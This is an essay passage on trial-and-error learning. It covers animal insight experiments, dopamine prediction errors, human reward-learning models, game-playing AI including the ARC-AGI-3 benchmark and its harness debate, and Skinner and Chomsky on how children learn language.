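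The apes' histories are the main source of doubt. Most of Köhler's chimpanzees had been born in the wild, and nobody knew what they had already done with sticks. In 1945 Herbert Birch gave a raking problem to six young chimpanzees raised in a laboratory, and only two solved it within half an hour. He then left sticks in their enclosure for three days. The chimpanzees played with the sticks and poked things with them, but had no food to reach for. Afterwards all six solved such problems within seconds.

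In 1984 Robert Epstein and colleagues reproduced the box problem with pigeons. They rewarded the birds for pushing a box towards a spot on the floor and, separately, for climbing on a box to peck a small toy banana. When the banana hung out of reach and the box was elsewhere, the pigeons looked from one to the other, then pushed the box under the banana, climbed up and pecked. Pigeons that had learned only one of the skills failed.

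An observer who saw only the final test would have called the pigeons' solution insight. The experiments show that a sudden solution is compatible with a long history of trial and error, though they don't show that apes solve problems as pigeons do. They also undermine Scheler's definition of intelligence, since a sudden response may depend heavily on training the observer never saw. Animals can learn to learn, solving new problems of a familiar kind faster after practising many others. Epstein had a theory of how animals combine the behaviours they have learned, but Thorndike's two laws, including the law of effect, don't explain this.

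### Reward prediction errors and dopamine

The tic-tac-toe rule uses the difference between what the learner expected and what it got, called the *reward prediction error*. A learner that corrects itself this way stops learning once it can predict the reward.

In the 1990s, Wolfram Schultz recorded from single cells in the midbrains of monkeys. The cells release dopamine, a chemical messenger. In a typical experiment a light came on and a drop of juice followed. In 1997 Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague pointed out that the cells fired as if they were reporting the reward prediction error. If we count the juice as a reward of 1, the pattern at the moment when juice is due looks like this:

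| Situation | Expected | Received | Error | Dopamine cells |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Juice, before the monkey has learned | 0 | 1 | +1 | Burst of firing |
| Juice after the light, once it has learned | 1 | 1 | 0 | No change |
| Light, then no juice | 1 | 0 | −1 | Firing drops |

After learning, the burst came when the light went on. The theory predicts this too, because the light was now the first unexpected sign of reward and raised the expected reward from 0 to 1. The match was impressive because computer scientists had worked out the rule for machines without knowing about these cells.

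The match in timing doesn't by itself show that animals learn from the signal. Later experiments provide better evidence. In one from 2013, researchers used light to switch on rats' dopamine cells just as an expected reward arrived, and the rats then learned about a cue they would otherwise have ignored. But this doesn't show that a person's performance in a given task comes from the same process. A person's brain could compute prediction errors even if the person solved the task mostly by remembering the answers.

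Dopamine cells also vary more than the table suggests. Some of their activity seems to track which action an animal took rather than whether the action was rewarded.

Prediction errors may also strengthen memories of single events, as well as slowly adjust values. In *Shared effects of one's own and others' experiences during reinforcement learning* (Woitow, Jang and colleagues, 2026), 79 young adults gambled on pictures whose category signalled the chance of winning. On some trials they instead watched another player, whose choices were generated by a computer. In a surprise test afterwards, people remembered pictures better if the player had gambled and the picture had signalled better prospects than expected. This held whether they had played or watched, so prediction errors need not come from the learner's own attempts.

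### Separating working memory from slow learning

Most laboratory studies of human reward learning use a task so simple that a person might just remember what worked. Collins (2025), in *A habit and working memory model as an alternative account*, aimed to measure how much learning remains after accounting for memory.

Each picture in her task goes with one of three keys. A participant sees a picture, presses a key and learns whether it was correct. The pictures in a block are easy to tell apart, such as a cow, an elephant and a tiger, and each appears 10 to 15 times. Every block uses new pictures, and their number varies from two to six.

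Varying the number of pictures separates working memory from reinforcement learning. Working memory gets worse with more pictures because it holds only a few items and loses them within seconds, while a value table can store values for six pictures without getting worse at any one of them. With two pictures, participants were nearly perfect after a try or two. With six, they improved gradually. Collins and others had explained this pattern by combining a fast, forgetful working memory with slow, standard reinforcement learning.

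Collins then looked at mistakes. Each picture has two wrong keys, so if people learn from negative feedback, their mistakes should tend to be on the wrong key they have tried less often. This was true when there were few pictures. With six pictures, people showed no sign of this tendency in four of the five data sets that included that many. In two data sets, late mistakes with many pictures tended to be the ones people had already made more often.

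Standard reinforcement learning cannot explain why people return to old mistakes with six pictures, even when Collins let the slow process ignore negative feedback. Working memory still helps a little with six pictures and should steer people away from those mistakes, so something else had to be pushing them back. The model that fitted best replaced the slow process with one Collins calls habit-like, which strengthens whatever key a person presses, right or wrong.

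The difference is easy to see in numbers. Suppose that each key starts at 1/3, the step size is 0.1, and a participant presses the same wrong key twice:

| | Reinforcement learning | Habit-like process |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| After one wrong press | 0.300 | 0.400 |
| After two wrong presses | 0.270 | 0.460 |

Reinforcement learning makes a third press less likely, while the habit-like process makes it more likely. The habit-like process is close to Thorndike's law of exercise, which he had abandoned, and does not include his law of effect.

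Collins tested the models on seven data sets covering 594 people, including 300 aged 8 to 30 and 49 patients with schizophrenia. In six of the sets the feedback was always truthful, and the model combining working memory and habit fitted best in all six, by a standard score that penalises extra adjustable parameters. It also fitted best in the seventh, where the right key earned positive feedback only 92 or 77 per cent of the time, so that a person would benefit from averaging over several trials. A model that added reinforcement learning to working memory and habit could reproduce the mistakes but fitted worse overall.

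### How memory can look like reward learning

A process that repeats whatever it did before performs at chance by itself, but Collins showed by simulation that it does well when combined with working memory. Working memory guides the person to the right key on the first few tries, and repeating that choice soon builds a habit of pressing it. The habit then no longer needs working memory to maintain it.

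A reinforcement-learning model would fit the result quite well, because the person chose the better option more and more often, as such a model predicts. With only two options, the experimenter is unlikely to notice the model's error, because a person who avoids the wrong option has to choose the right one, so the test needs at least two wrong options. Memory can also look like a high learning rate, since someone who remembers the last answer seems to have learned it in one step. A tendency to repeat choices can look like a tendency to learn more from success than from failure.

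Patients with schizophrenia do worse than others on many reward-learning tasks, and researchers took this as a sign of damage to the brain's slow reward system. Wimmer and Poldrack (2021), in *Reward learning and working memory*, report that a working-memory deficit explains the difference better. If so, a treatment aimed at the reward system might miss the problem.

### Neural networks inside a cognitive model

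Collins compared models that she had written by hand, so she could have missed a better one. Eckstein, Summerfield and colleagues (2026) reduced this risk in *Hybrid neural–cognitive models reveal how memory shapes human reward learning* by using artificial neural networks to find the equations.

Eckstein and colleagues recruited people online to choose repeatedly among four options, each worth between 1 and 100 points. The number of points drifted over time, so the best option changed. The final data covered 862 people and over 600,000 choices. They fitted each model to most of the participants and then measured how often it predicted the next choice of the remaining participants. Guessing would be right 25 per cent of the time.

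They started with the best of 48 hand-written versions of reinforcement learning. They also used a recurrent neural network, which carries a memory from one trial to the next and can learn almost any rule. The network did much better, but it was hard to see why. So they built models in between, starting with the hand-written one and replacing or loosening the constraints on one part at a time.

| Model | What it may use | Choices predicted |
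|---|---|---|
| Best hand-written reinforcement learning | One running value per option, with a fixed formula | 60.6% |
| Same structure, with a learned formula | One running value per option, with any formula | 60.8% |
| Context added | Also the values of the other options | 65.4% |
| Memory added | A separate memory of past rewards and choices | 68.3% |
| Unrestricted network | Anything it can carry forward | 68.3% |

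The step from the first row to the second made no significant difference, and training produced a formula much like the textbook one, so the formula was not the problem. The model fails because it uses a single running number per option both as its memory and as its basis for choice. When Eckstein and colleagues gave it a separate memory, it matched the unrestricted network.

The successful model converts the latest reward directly into a value instead of using it to adjust an old estimate. Its memory determines the conversion. Part of the memory tracks the last few rewards and part tracks the whole history, which indicates whether 50 points is good for this game.

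A running average of past rewards does not fully explain people's choices. Suppose an option pays 40 and then 60, and on another occasion pays 80 and then 60. An average that starts at 50 and moves halfway to each reward ends at 52.5 in the rising case and 62.5 in the falling one. A learner that relies on this average is more likely to stay with the option after a fall, but people were more likely to stay after a rise, as if they expected it to continue. They also made long runs of the same choice, interrupted by quick passes through all four options, which looks more like a plan for checking the alternatives than like random choice.

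Eckstein and colleagues model Thorndike's two laws separately, with one part that learns from rewards and another that learns from past actions. In Collins's best model, the slow process ignores whether a choice succeeded, but in theirs, rewards from many trials ago still affect how a person treats the next reward. Different tasks may explain this disagreement. Collins's correct answers never changed within a block, so people could safely rely on habit. In Eckstein's task, the rewards from the four options kept drifting, so anyone who stopped tracking them would have lost points.

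Both results count against the idea that people learn by keeping one value per action and adjusting it slightly after each reward. Neither is final, because a model comparison ranks only the models it includes, and Collins accepts that a version of reinforcement learning she didn't test might explain the mistakes. Eckstein and colleagues fitted one model to everybody, so some of a flexible network's advantage may come from working out what sort of player someone is from their early choices, and not from following how each person learns. Their checks suggest that this doesn't account for the main results, but don't rule out that it contributed. Even the best model mispredicted nearly a third of the choices.

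### Minutes in the laboratory and years outside it

Each of these human tasks takes about an hour, and a participant sees the same picture or option again within seconds, which favours the use of working memory. A toddler learning to walk practises for months, and working memory cannot hold that much experience.

Wimmer and Poldrack tested how the timing of practice affects learning. Participants learned by trial and error which response to each abstract shape would win money or avoid losing it. They saw some shapes seven times within about a minute and others seven times over about 15 minutes. By the end of training, one group got 89 per cent right on the closely packed shapes and 58 per cent on the spaced ones. After resting for about 13 minutes, this group had to choose between shapes, and scored 75 per cent on the packed shapes and 76 per cent on the spaced ones. A group tested without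 the rest scored 77 and 63 per cent. People with a larger working memory did better on the packed shapes but not on the spaced ones.

So a laboratory task that repeats its items quickly may measure a kind of learning that fades during a short rest, while slower, more durable learning also takes place. The evidence is modest, because each group had 27 people and the effect of the rest was statistically significant only after adjusting for people's performance at the end of training. The experiment also did not show whether the durable learning comes from reward or is the kind of habit Collins describes.

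### What defenders of reinforcement learning can still maintain

A defender of Silver and colleagues can point out that Collins tested one family of algorithms. In the broad sense, reinforcement learning is the problem of how to act to collect the most reward, and people who combine memory with habit solve it fairly well. A learner that uses a mental map, like Tolman's rats, also counts as a reinforcement learner. This reply is fair, since Silver and colleagues never claimed that people use a table of values. But it makes their theory harder to test, because almost any way of improving with experience would then be reinforcement learning.

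Another possible defence is that Collins did find reinforcement learning, but in the fast process, which she calls working memory, instead of the slow one. The fast process does learn from success and failure. In the task with unreliable feedback, she modelled it with nearly the same equation as reinforcement learning, plus forgetting and a limit on how much it can handle. Collins considers whether the brain's reward system might work this way, but thinks it unlikely, because when researchers test people much later, without feedback, their choices do look as standard reinforcement learning predicts. But that result is also evidence for slow learning from reward, which her own data didn't show. She allows that such learning may occur in the brain and contribute little to behaviour in tasks like hers.

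The dopamine evidence remains strong for animals, and the human experiments do not contradict it. It would be surprising if people had lost a system that monkeys and rats share.

These results support the thesis that intelligence is trial and error with memory more than they support the textbook algorithm. In each human task, people acted, saw what happened and did better, and memory explained much of how they improved, which supports the weak form of the thesis. The strong form says that trial and error with memory is sufficient for intelligence, and on this point the human experiments are less like Thorndike's puzzle boxes than they seem. Collins's participants read instructions that described the structure of the task, including that the feedback was truthful and that the right answers would not change within a block, whereas Thorndike's cats had to find out for themselves that there was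 anything to learn.

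## People and machines learning unfamiliar games

A person playing an unfamiliar video game without being told the rules is in nearly the same position as Thorndike's cats, and has to press buttons and watch what happens. A program can play the same game through the same buttons, so researchers can compare how much practice each needs to reach a given score.

### The Atari comparison

Until about 2013 most researchers thought neural networks were too slow and inaccurate to be useful in games, according to Plaat. Faster graphics processors then allowed a simple network to learn Atari video games from the pixels on the screen. In 2015 a DeepMind team led by Volodymyr Mnih published results for 49 of these games.

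The network received the last four screens and learned to estimate the future reward from each joystick action. Its training rule was related to the one in the tic-tac-toe example, with changes in the game's score as the reward. The team used the same settings for every game but trained a new network from scratch each time.

Each network played for about 924 hours, or 38 days. A professional games tester practised each game for about two hours. The team then put the results on a scale where random play gets 0 and the tester gets 100:

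score = 100 × (program − random play) / (tester − random play)

If random play earns 200 points, the tester 1,200 and the program 950, the program's normalized score is 75. It reached at least 75 on 29 of the 49 games. Its normalized score was 1,327 on Breakout, where the player knocks bricks out of a wall with a ball. It scored 0 on Montezuma's Revenge, where the player has to climb ladders and dodge a skull to fetch a key before earning any points. A learner that starts by acting at random almost never gets that far.

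"Human level" here meant one tester's score after two hours, and the program had about 460 times as much practice. Later programs needed less. In 2021, Weirui Ye and colleagues' EfficientZero had a median score of 109 over 26 games after only two hours of play on each. It learned a model of each game and planned with it, much as Tolman thought his rats used a map, and it trained for further hours on the data from its play.

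### What people bring to a game

In 2017 Pedro Tsividis and colleagues recruited people online to play four Atari games for at least 15 minutes. Most learned to play well in minutes, while the best programs of the time needed hundreds of hours. The team then varied the conditions in Frostbite, where the player builds an igloo by jumping between ice floes. Blurring the objects so that players could not recognise them made little difference. People who first read the manual or watched someone else play started better, so they had learned from instruction and imitation before making any attempts of their own.

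Rachit Dubey and colleagues tested the role of prior knowledge more thoroughly in 2018. They built a simple platform game with ladders, hazards and a key, then redrew it several times, each time making one kind of prior knowledge useless.

| Version of the game | Average time people took |
|---|---|
| Original | About 2 minutes |
| Objects replaced by plain coloured blocks | About 4 minutes |
| Objects drawn to look like something misleading | About 6 minutes |
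| Objects of the same kind no longer look alike | About 8 minutes |
| All knowledge about objects made useless | Over 20 minutes |

A reinforcement learner with a built-in reward for curiosity needed about 4 million actions, equivalent to 37 hours of play, to learn the original game. Hiding what the objects were made no difference, because the learner had no prior knowledge of them. It learned more slowly only in the version where similar things looked different.

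Prior knowledge therefore explains a large part of people's speed, though even on the slowest version they needed only about a hundredth of the program's time. They still had some prior knowledge, such as that games have goals. The experiment cannot show where this knowledge came from. A player may have learned about ladders by climbing them or hearing about them, and may have been born expecting objects to hold together.

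In 2021 Tsividis and colleagues put some of this knowledge into a program. It started with general ideas about objects, agents and goals, guessed the rules of each game, tested its guesses and planned accordingly. On 90 simple games it learned about as efficiently as people, while standard deep reinforcement learning needed far more practice.

### Replaying episodes and acting on them

The 2015 Atari program stored its last million experiences, each consisting of a screen, an action, a reward and the next screen. For each update it drew 32 of them at random. This let it learn from the same event many times and kept long runs of similar screens from skewing its estimates. When the team removed the store, the program's score on Breakout fell from about 317 points to about 10.

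Replay still changes the network slowly. In 2016 Charles Blundell and colleagues at DeepMind built a learner that acts directly on its memories. For each action in each situation, it stores the highest total reward that has ever followed. In a new situation, it finds the most similar ones it remembers, averages their stored rewards for each action, and picks the action with the highest average. A single good game can change its behaviour at once. On the five Atari games they tried, it generally improved much sooner than learners that rely on slow changes to a network.

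Storing the best result is risky when luck plays a part. Suppose one lever always pays 5 and another pays 10 one time in five and nothing otherwise, for an average of 2. After one lucky pull, the learner has stored 10 for the second lever and 5 for the first, so it keeps pulling the worse one.

In 2023 Xiangshuai Zeng and colleagues compared replay with acting on remembered episodes in simulated agents navigating mazes. Agents that acted on single episodes typically improved faster at first, but replay could eventually lead to a better solution. An agent that repeats the first route that worked is less likely to look for a shorter one. Either use of memory made a meaningful difference only when the maze was complicated and the agent had few attempts.

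So episodic memory can support learning in the way the trial-and-error account requires, but it is unclear whether it evolved for that purpose. Boyle and Brown (2024), in *Why might animals remember?*, list learning from a single event among its proposed functions, along with finding hidden food and keeping track of allies. They report that nobody has conclusively established any of these, and that episodic memory may have begun as a by-product of the ability to imagine the future.

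### Learning to learn

In the 1940s Harry Harlow gave monkeys a choice between two unfamiliar objects, one of which always hid food. After six trials he replaced the pair with a new one. The monkeys had to guess on the first trial with each new pair, but after a few hundred pairs they nearly always chose correctly from the second trial on. They had learned how this kind of problem works, as well as which object to pick.

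Jane Wang and colleagues at DeepMind reproduced this in a recurrent neural network in 2016. At each step, the network received its last action and the resulting reward as input. Ordinary reinforcement learning slowly adjusted its connections over thousands of short tasks of the same type. The team then froze the connections and gave the network new tasks. It still improved within each one, because its activity held a record of what had happened so far.

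In one set of tasks, the left of two levers paid out with probability p and the right with probability 1 − p, and p changed with every task. Suppose that all values of p are equally likely and that the first pull, on the left, wins. The best estimate for the left lever then rises from 1/2 to 2/3, and the estimate for the right falls to 1/3, although it has not been pulled. A value table with a step size of 0.1 would raise the left lever's estimate only to 0.55 and leave the right one's at 0.5. The trained network used the link between the levers, although nobody had programmed it in. In another task it behaved as if it had a model of its surroundings, although it was trained with a model-free method.

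Slow trial and error over years could produce a brain that learns a new game in minutes by remembering the last few moves. This is the best case for the claim that intelligence is trial and error with memory, because the claim then does not require people to learn a new game by adjusting values a little after each attempt. The laboratory results count against that kind of learning. Years of slow learning would also explain why Dubey's players slowed down when the game stopped resembling the world they knew.

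But the network learned quickly only on tasks like those it had practised, which the researchers had chosen. In 2023 DeepMind's Adaptive Agent Team trained an agent on a much wider range. It moved around simulated three-dimensional rooms in which some objects turned into others when they touched, under hidden rules that varied from task to task. More than 10⁴⁰ tasks were possible, and an automatic procedure kept choosing ones that were neither too easy nor too hard for the agent.

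After training, the team froze the agent's connections and gave it several attempts at each new task. On tasks the team had written by hand and kept out of training, the agent improved from one attempt to the next about as fast as human players did. However, all the tasks took place in one kind of world, and the agent had far more practice in it than the people did. The agent also had no one to explain things to it, whereas children have adults who do. Its success shows that instruction isn't always necessary for quick adaptation, but it doesn't show that people adapt without it.

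### ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of games built to compare how efficiently people and machines learn something new. The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, released it in March 2026 and described it in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026).

The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, the player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nothing on the screen moves between turns, so reflexes don't matter. Nobody tells the player what the keys do or what counts as winning. Each game has several levels, and later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones.

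The designers wanted the games to require only simple physics and the kind of expectations that Chollet thinks are inborn. They left out letters, numbers, pictures of familiar things such as keys, and conventions such as green for "go". Apart from the easy opening levels, they aimed to reject any level that random play would solve more than once in 10,000 tries. The public can play 25 of the games. The foundation uses another 55 to test commercial models and 55 more, which it guards more closely, for its competition.

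### Scoring actions against people

The foundation paid 486 members of the public to play 414 candidate games at a centre in San Francisco. Ten people tried each game, without instructions, and the designers kept it only if at least two of them finished every level. When the foundation says that humans can solve 100 per cent of the games, it means that every game passed this test, not that a typical person can solve them all. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the foundation's records of play that the average tester scored 48 per cent on the public games, by the measure used for machines.

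That measure counts actions. The baseline for each level is roughly the median number of actions among the people who completed it, and the machine's score for the level is:

level score = (baseline actions / machine's actions)²

A machine that takes 100 actions where the baseline is 10 gets 1 per cent. The ratio inside the brackets cannot exceed 1.15, so one lucky shortcut can't make up for failures elsewhere. Later levels count for more, with level 1 having a weight of 1, level 2 a weight of 2, and so on. A machine that completes three levels of a five-level game might do as follows:

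| Level | Weight | Baseline actions | Machine's actions | Level score | Weight × score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10 | 10 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 2 | 10 | 20 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 3 | 20 | 40 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 4 | 25 | Not completed | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 5 | 30 | Not reached | 0 | 0 |

The weights add up to 15, so the game score is 2.25/15, or 15 per cent. The total score is the average of all the game scores.

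Squaring the ratio penalises blind trial and error, as intended. A machine can reason at any length between moves without penalty, because only the moves count.

### From 0.5 to 62.7 per cent

A language model needs a *harness* to play a game. This software passes the screen to the model, carries out its moves and controls what the model keeps from one move to the next. ARC Prize compares models on its Standard harness, which gives every model the same brief instructions and lets it carry forward the notes it chooses to write.

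On this harness, the best model at release, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50 per cent. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports lower scores for the next models, 0.43 per cent for GPT-5.5 and 0.18 per cent for Opus 4.7. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol later scored 7.8 per cent. On 24 July, Claude Opus 5 scored 30.16 per cent, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026). In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

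The companies had not seen any of the games behind those figures, but their models may still have had relevant practice. The foundation believes that some models had in effect trained, intentionally or not, on huge numbers of puzzles resembling its two earlier tests. As evidence, the *ARC-AGI-3* paper describes how Google's Gemini 3 used the correct colours for the numbers in one of those puzzles, although the prompt had not mentioned colours. The foundation therefore designed the private games in ARC-AGI-3 to differ from the public ones.

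A company could still generate thousands of strange games and train a model on them by trial and error, which would be learning to learn on a large scale. The model would gain a real ability to adapt. Under Chollet's definition, this practice would count against the model's efficiency, but the ARC-AGI-3 score counts only actions taken during the test.

### The same model with more of its memory

GPT-6 Astra also scored 99.9 per cent, on a different harness, which ARC Prize calls the Provider Adapter because it lets a model use the memory features its developer designed. For Astra, the harness preserves the model's private reasoning between requests and compresses the record when it grows too long, instead of cutting it off.

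OpenAI had argued for such features in July. It found that the official harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning after every move, so the model had its past moves and brief notes but not the reasoning behind them. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters, which is enough for at most 42 full screens of 4,096 cells at one character per cell. With its reasoning kept and old material summarised, Sol scored 38.3 per cent on the public games, up from 13.3, and produced a sixth as much text.

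Astra's results by reasoning effort, a setting for how much the model thinks before it replies, show how much the harness mattered:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra's training was the same in both columns, so the difference comes from what the model had available while it played. Much of its apparent inability to learn a new game was an inability to retain what it had learned, which supports the part of the thesis about memory. On the Standard harness, Astra played rather like a person with amnesia and a notebook. It kept good notes, inventing a compact shorthand for the positions of objects and the order of planned moves, but it still lost a great deal of information.

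The bottom row complicates the explanation. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra with its reasoning effort set to none on the Provider Adapter beat Astra at maximum effort on the Standard harness by 34 points. With reasoning turned off, there should be little private reasoning to preserve, so some of the advantage probably comes from the compression or the conversation format. OpenAI says it trains its models to work with their reasoning retained, so the Standard harness also puts them in unfamiliar conditions. ARC Prize has not published a test that separates these causes.

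### Why the two figures should stay apart

After Astra's launch, many people compared its score of 99.9 per cent with Sol's 7.8. The first figure comes from the Provider Adapter and the second from the Standard harness, so the gap reflects both a better model and a better memory. TNW admits that its own coverage made the same mistake. On the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7 per cent to Sol's 7.8, which is still a large improvement.

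There are reasons to use either harness. The Standard harness tests every company's models under the same conditions, and The Decoder reports that ARC Prize defended it on those grounds when OpenAI complained. ARC Prize also thinks that a future AGI should be able to solve the games while deciding for itself what to write down. It has reason to distrust elaborate harnesses, since one designed by researchers at Duke University raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0 to 97.1 per cent on one game and left it at 0 on another. But the Provider Adapter's features are not specific to these games. People at the test centre also remembered their reasoning from one move to the next without having to write it down, and in that respect the Provider Adapter matches their situation better.

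The claim that Astra surpassed people depends on its results with the Provider Adapter. With that adapter at maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels, and 51.7 per cent fewer per level on average. ARC Prize had expected machines to need much more exploration than people even when they succeeded. It now reports that once a leading model has worked out a game's mechanics, it generally plays about as efficiently as a person. Astra's run on the Standard harness cost $26,098, or about $475 a game, compared with roughly $13 per game attempted for a human tester before bonuses. ARC Prize does not claim that Astra is AGI, and notes that its games, unlike most of life, have fixed rules and definite endings.

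### Newer results

Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, a news report on results that the foundation released on 4 December, gives the latest scores. The gap between harnesses remained:

| Model | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | Not given |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

In the foundation's separate public competition, systems must run without an internet connection, on a single graphics processor and within nine hours, according to *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026). Tufa Labs won with 72.56 per cent. It had also won a small 2025 preview with only three hidden games, scoring 12.58 per cent. Its preview entry worked almost entirely by trial and error. A network used reinforcement learning to predict which actions would change the screen, and the system, like the runner-up, explored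 as widely as possible in the hope of finding a winning sequence.

### Memory that outlasts the game

In these tests a model's connections don't change, and what it works out about one game doesn't make it better at the next. People keep what they learn, and Silver and Sutton want machines that go on learning for months. The systems that come closest so far store their experience outside the network. The competition's first prize for a paper went to Alexis Fox and colleagues, whose system, as Faisal describes it, keeps a complete record of what the model saw and did, which the model can search with code. This is a kind of episodic memory, though the model recalls something only when it runs a search.

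The software company Agno has tried passing such memories from one model to another. It reports that Gemini 3.7 Flash, a small model, scored 37.33 on ARC-AGI-3 games by itself and 96.42 when it started with notes that GPT-5.6 had written while playing. With the notes, it also used a third as many tokens (the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes) per game. Agno sells software for building such systems, and its scores are not among ARC Prize's verified results. If the notes described the same games, Gemini was using what GPT-5.6 had learned by trial and error, much as a person uses a walkthrough.

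## Language: studies of children, training experiments and conversation tests

Gemini could use GPT-5.6's notes only because both models can read and write. Language lets one learner benefit from another's trials, so the trial-and-error account has to explain how anyone learns language itself.

### Skinner on rewarded speech

In *Verbal Behavior* (1957; reissued by the B. F. Skinner Foundation, 2020), the American psychologist B. F. Skinner argued that rewards teach children to speak. He had spent years training rats and pigeons. A rat that gets a food pellet for pressing a bar presses it more often, and Skinner called the pellet a *reinforcer*. He thought speech worked the same way, except that its rewards come through other people. A thirsty man, for example, can walk to a drinking fountain, or he can ask somebody to bring him a glass of water.

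Skinner classified remarks by what controls them. A *mand*, such as "Water!", depends on what the speaker lacks and brings a particular result. A *tact*, such as "That's a dog", depends on what the speaker can see or hear, and usually earns approval. A child starts with shapeless sounds, and adults reward the ones that come closest to words.

Skinner distrusted the usual explanation that people speak to express ideas. In his view, if we say a remark is confusing because the idea behind it is unclear, we have observed only the remark and invented the idea to explain it.

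### Chomsky's reply

In *A Review of B. F. Skinner's Verbal Behavior* (1959), the linguist Noam Chomsky in turn accused Skinner of invention. He accepted that "stimulus" and "reinforcement" have clear meanings for a rat in a box, but asked what they mean in conversation.

Skinner wrote that a person who looks at a painting and says "Dutch" is responding to subtle properties of the painting. Chomsky pointed out that the person might have said "Clashes with the wallpaper" or "Remember our camping trip last summer?" Skinner would have to name a different property for each remark, and could do so only after hearing it. Skinner used "reinforcement" just as vaguely, allowing that readers centuries later could reinforce a writer who would never know about it. Chomsky concluded that "X is reinforced by Y" had come to mean roughly that X likes or wants Y. Skinner's terms therefore explain no more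 than everyday words do unless they keep their laboratory sense, in which case they cover very little speech.

Chomsky also denied that learning requires reward. He cited latent learning in rats, and monkeys that learned to tell objects apart when their only reward was a 30-second look out of a window. A young child of immigrants may pick up perfect speech from other children in the street, while the parents work hard at the language and never master its subtleties.

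People understand new sentences that don't resemble familiar ones in any simple way. From this, Chomsky inferred that each speaker has internalised a *grammar*, a system of rules that generates the sentences of the language. All normal children quickly build comparable grammars, which suggested to him that human beings are "somehow specially designed to do this".

The psychologist Kenneth MacCorquodale answered in 1970 that Skinner had offered a hypothesis about everyday speech, not a finished theory. He added that much of Chomsky's review attacked an idea Skinner rejected, that rewards work by satisfying needs such as hunger. Rewards certainly affect speech. Chomsky himself mentions experiments in which volunteers, usually without noticing, produced more plural nouns when the experimenter said "good" after each one, though they already knew how to form plurals.

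### What parents reward

In 1959 Chomsky assumed that children hear corrections when they say something ungrammatical. Roger Brown and Camille Hanlon checked this in 1970, using transcripts of three American children, Adam, Eve and Sarah, talking at home with their parents. They found that parents approved or disapproved mostly according to whether the child's statement was true. When Eve said "He a girl" about her mother, her mother agreed with her. When Sarah said "There's the animal farmhouse", which is grammatical, her mother corrected her because the building was a lighthouse. Parents also seemed to understand ungrammatical questions about as well as grammatical ones.

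Later researchers found subtler feedback. For example, parents of two-year-olds repeat faulty sentences, often with corrections, somewhat more frequently than good ones. A child could learn from this, but slowly. If parents repeated 20 per cent of faulty sentences and 12 per cent of good ones, and a child thought a sentence was equally likely to be either, one repetition would raise the probability that it was faulty from 50 per cent to only 0.20/(0.20 + 0.12), or about 63 per cent.

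Feedback has a clearer effect on the sounds of speech. In 2003 Michael Goldstein and colleagues asked some mothers to smile at, approach and touch their eight-month-old babies right after they babbled. Other mothers did the same equally often, but at moments unrelated to their baby's sounds. Only the first group of babies began to make more speech-like syllables. This is good evidence for the weak form of the thesis on pronunciation.

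In 1962 Eric Lenneberg described an eight-year-old boy who had been unable to articulate words since birth but understood English, including complicated instructions. He could never try out a sentence and see how people responded, though he could still learn from their reactions when he followed an instruction wrongly. He is only one child, but the case suggests that people can learn to understand grammar without practising it aloud.

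### Do children hear enough?

If rewards don't teach grammar, children have to infer it from what they hear. Chomsky and his followers argued that this evidence is too thin. Their favourite example is how English forms questions. To turn "The man is hungry" into a question, a speaker moves "is" to the front. The correct rule depends on the structure of the sentence, because it moves the main clause's "is". But a child could conclude that the rule is to move the first "is", which would turn "The man who is tall is hungry" into "Is the man who tall is hungry?"

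In 1987 Stephen Crain and Mineharu Nakayama prompted 30 children aged three to five to ask such questions. The children made many mistakes, but none made the one that the simple rule predicts. Geoffrey Pullum and Barbara Scholz replied in 2002 that sentences that reveal the correct rule are not rare in print. Julie Legate and Charles Yang then counted these sentences in recorded speech to two children and found fewer than one per thousand questions.

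Another difficulty is that children hear examples of what people say but get no list of what people don't say. A child who knows "give the museum a painting" might assume that "donate the museum a painting" is fine too, and nothing the child hears will contradict it. One answer is that a learner who has heard "donate" hundreds of times, and expected to hear "donate the museum a painting" but never did, has a reason to drop it. For this to work, the learner must make predictions and notice when they fail.

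### Predicting the next word

Language models learn this way. In the first stage of training, called pretraining, the model processes text written by people and, at each point, gives every word in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Training then adjusts the model based on the actual next word.

Suppose that a model knows only three words that could follow "She poured the", and the text continues with "tea". The model keeps a score for each word and converts the scores into probabilities. The error is 1 minus the probability for the word that occurred, and 0 minus the probability for the others. If training adds each error to the word's score, the probabilities change like this:

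| Next word | Probability before | Error | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| milk | 0.60 | −0.60 | 0.32 |
| tea | 0.30 | +0.70 | 0.59 |
| sand | 0.10 | −0.10 | 0.09 |

Adding an error to a score multiplies the word's probability by e (about 2.718) raised to that error, and the model then rescales the results to add up to 1. For "tea", 0.30 × e^0.7 is 0.604, which becomes 0.59 after rescaling. In a real model, training makes much smaller adjustments to the billions of connections that produce the scores, so an example such as "She poured the" also changes the model's predictions after "He drank the".

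Researchers measure success by *perplexity*, roughly the number of equally likely words the model is choosing among. For a single word, it is 1 divided by the word's probability, so here it falls from 3.3 to 1.7.

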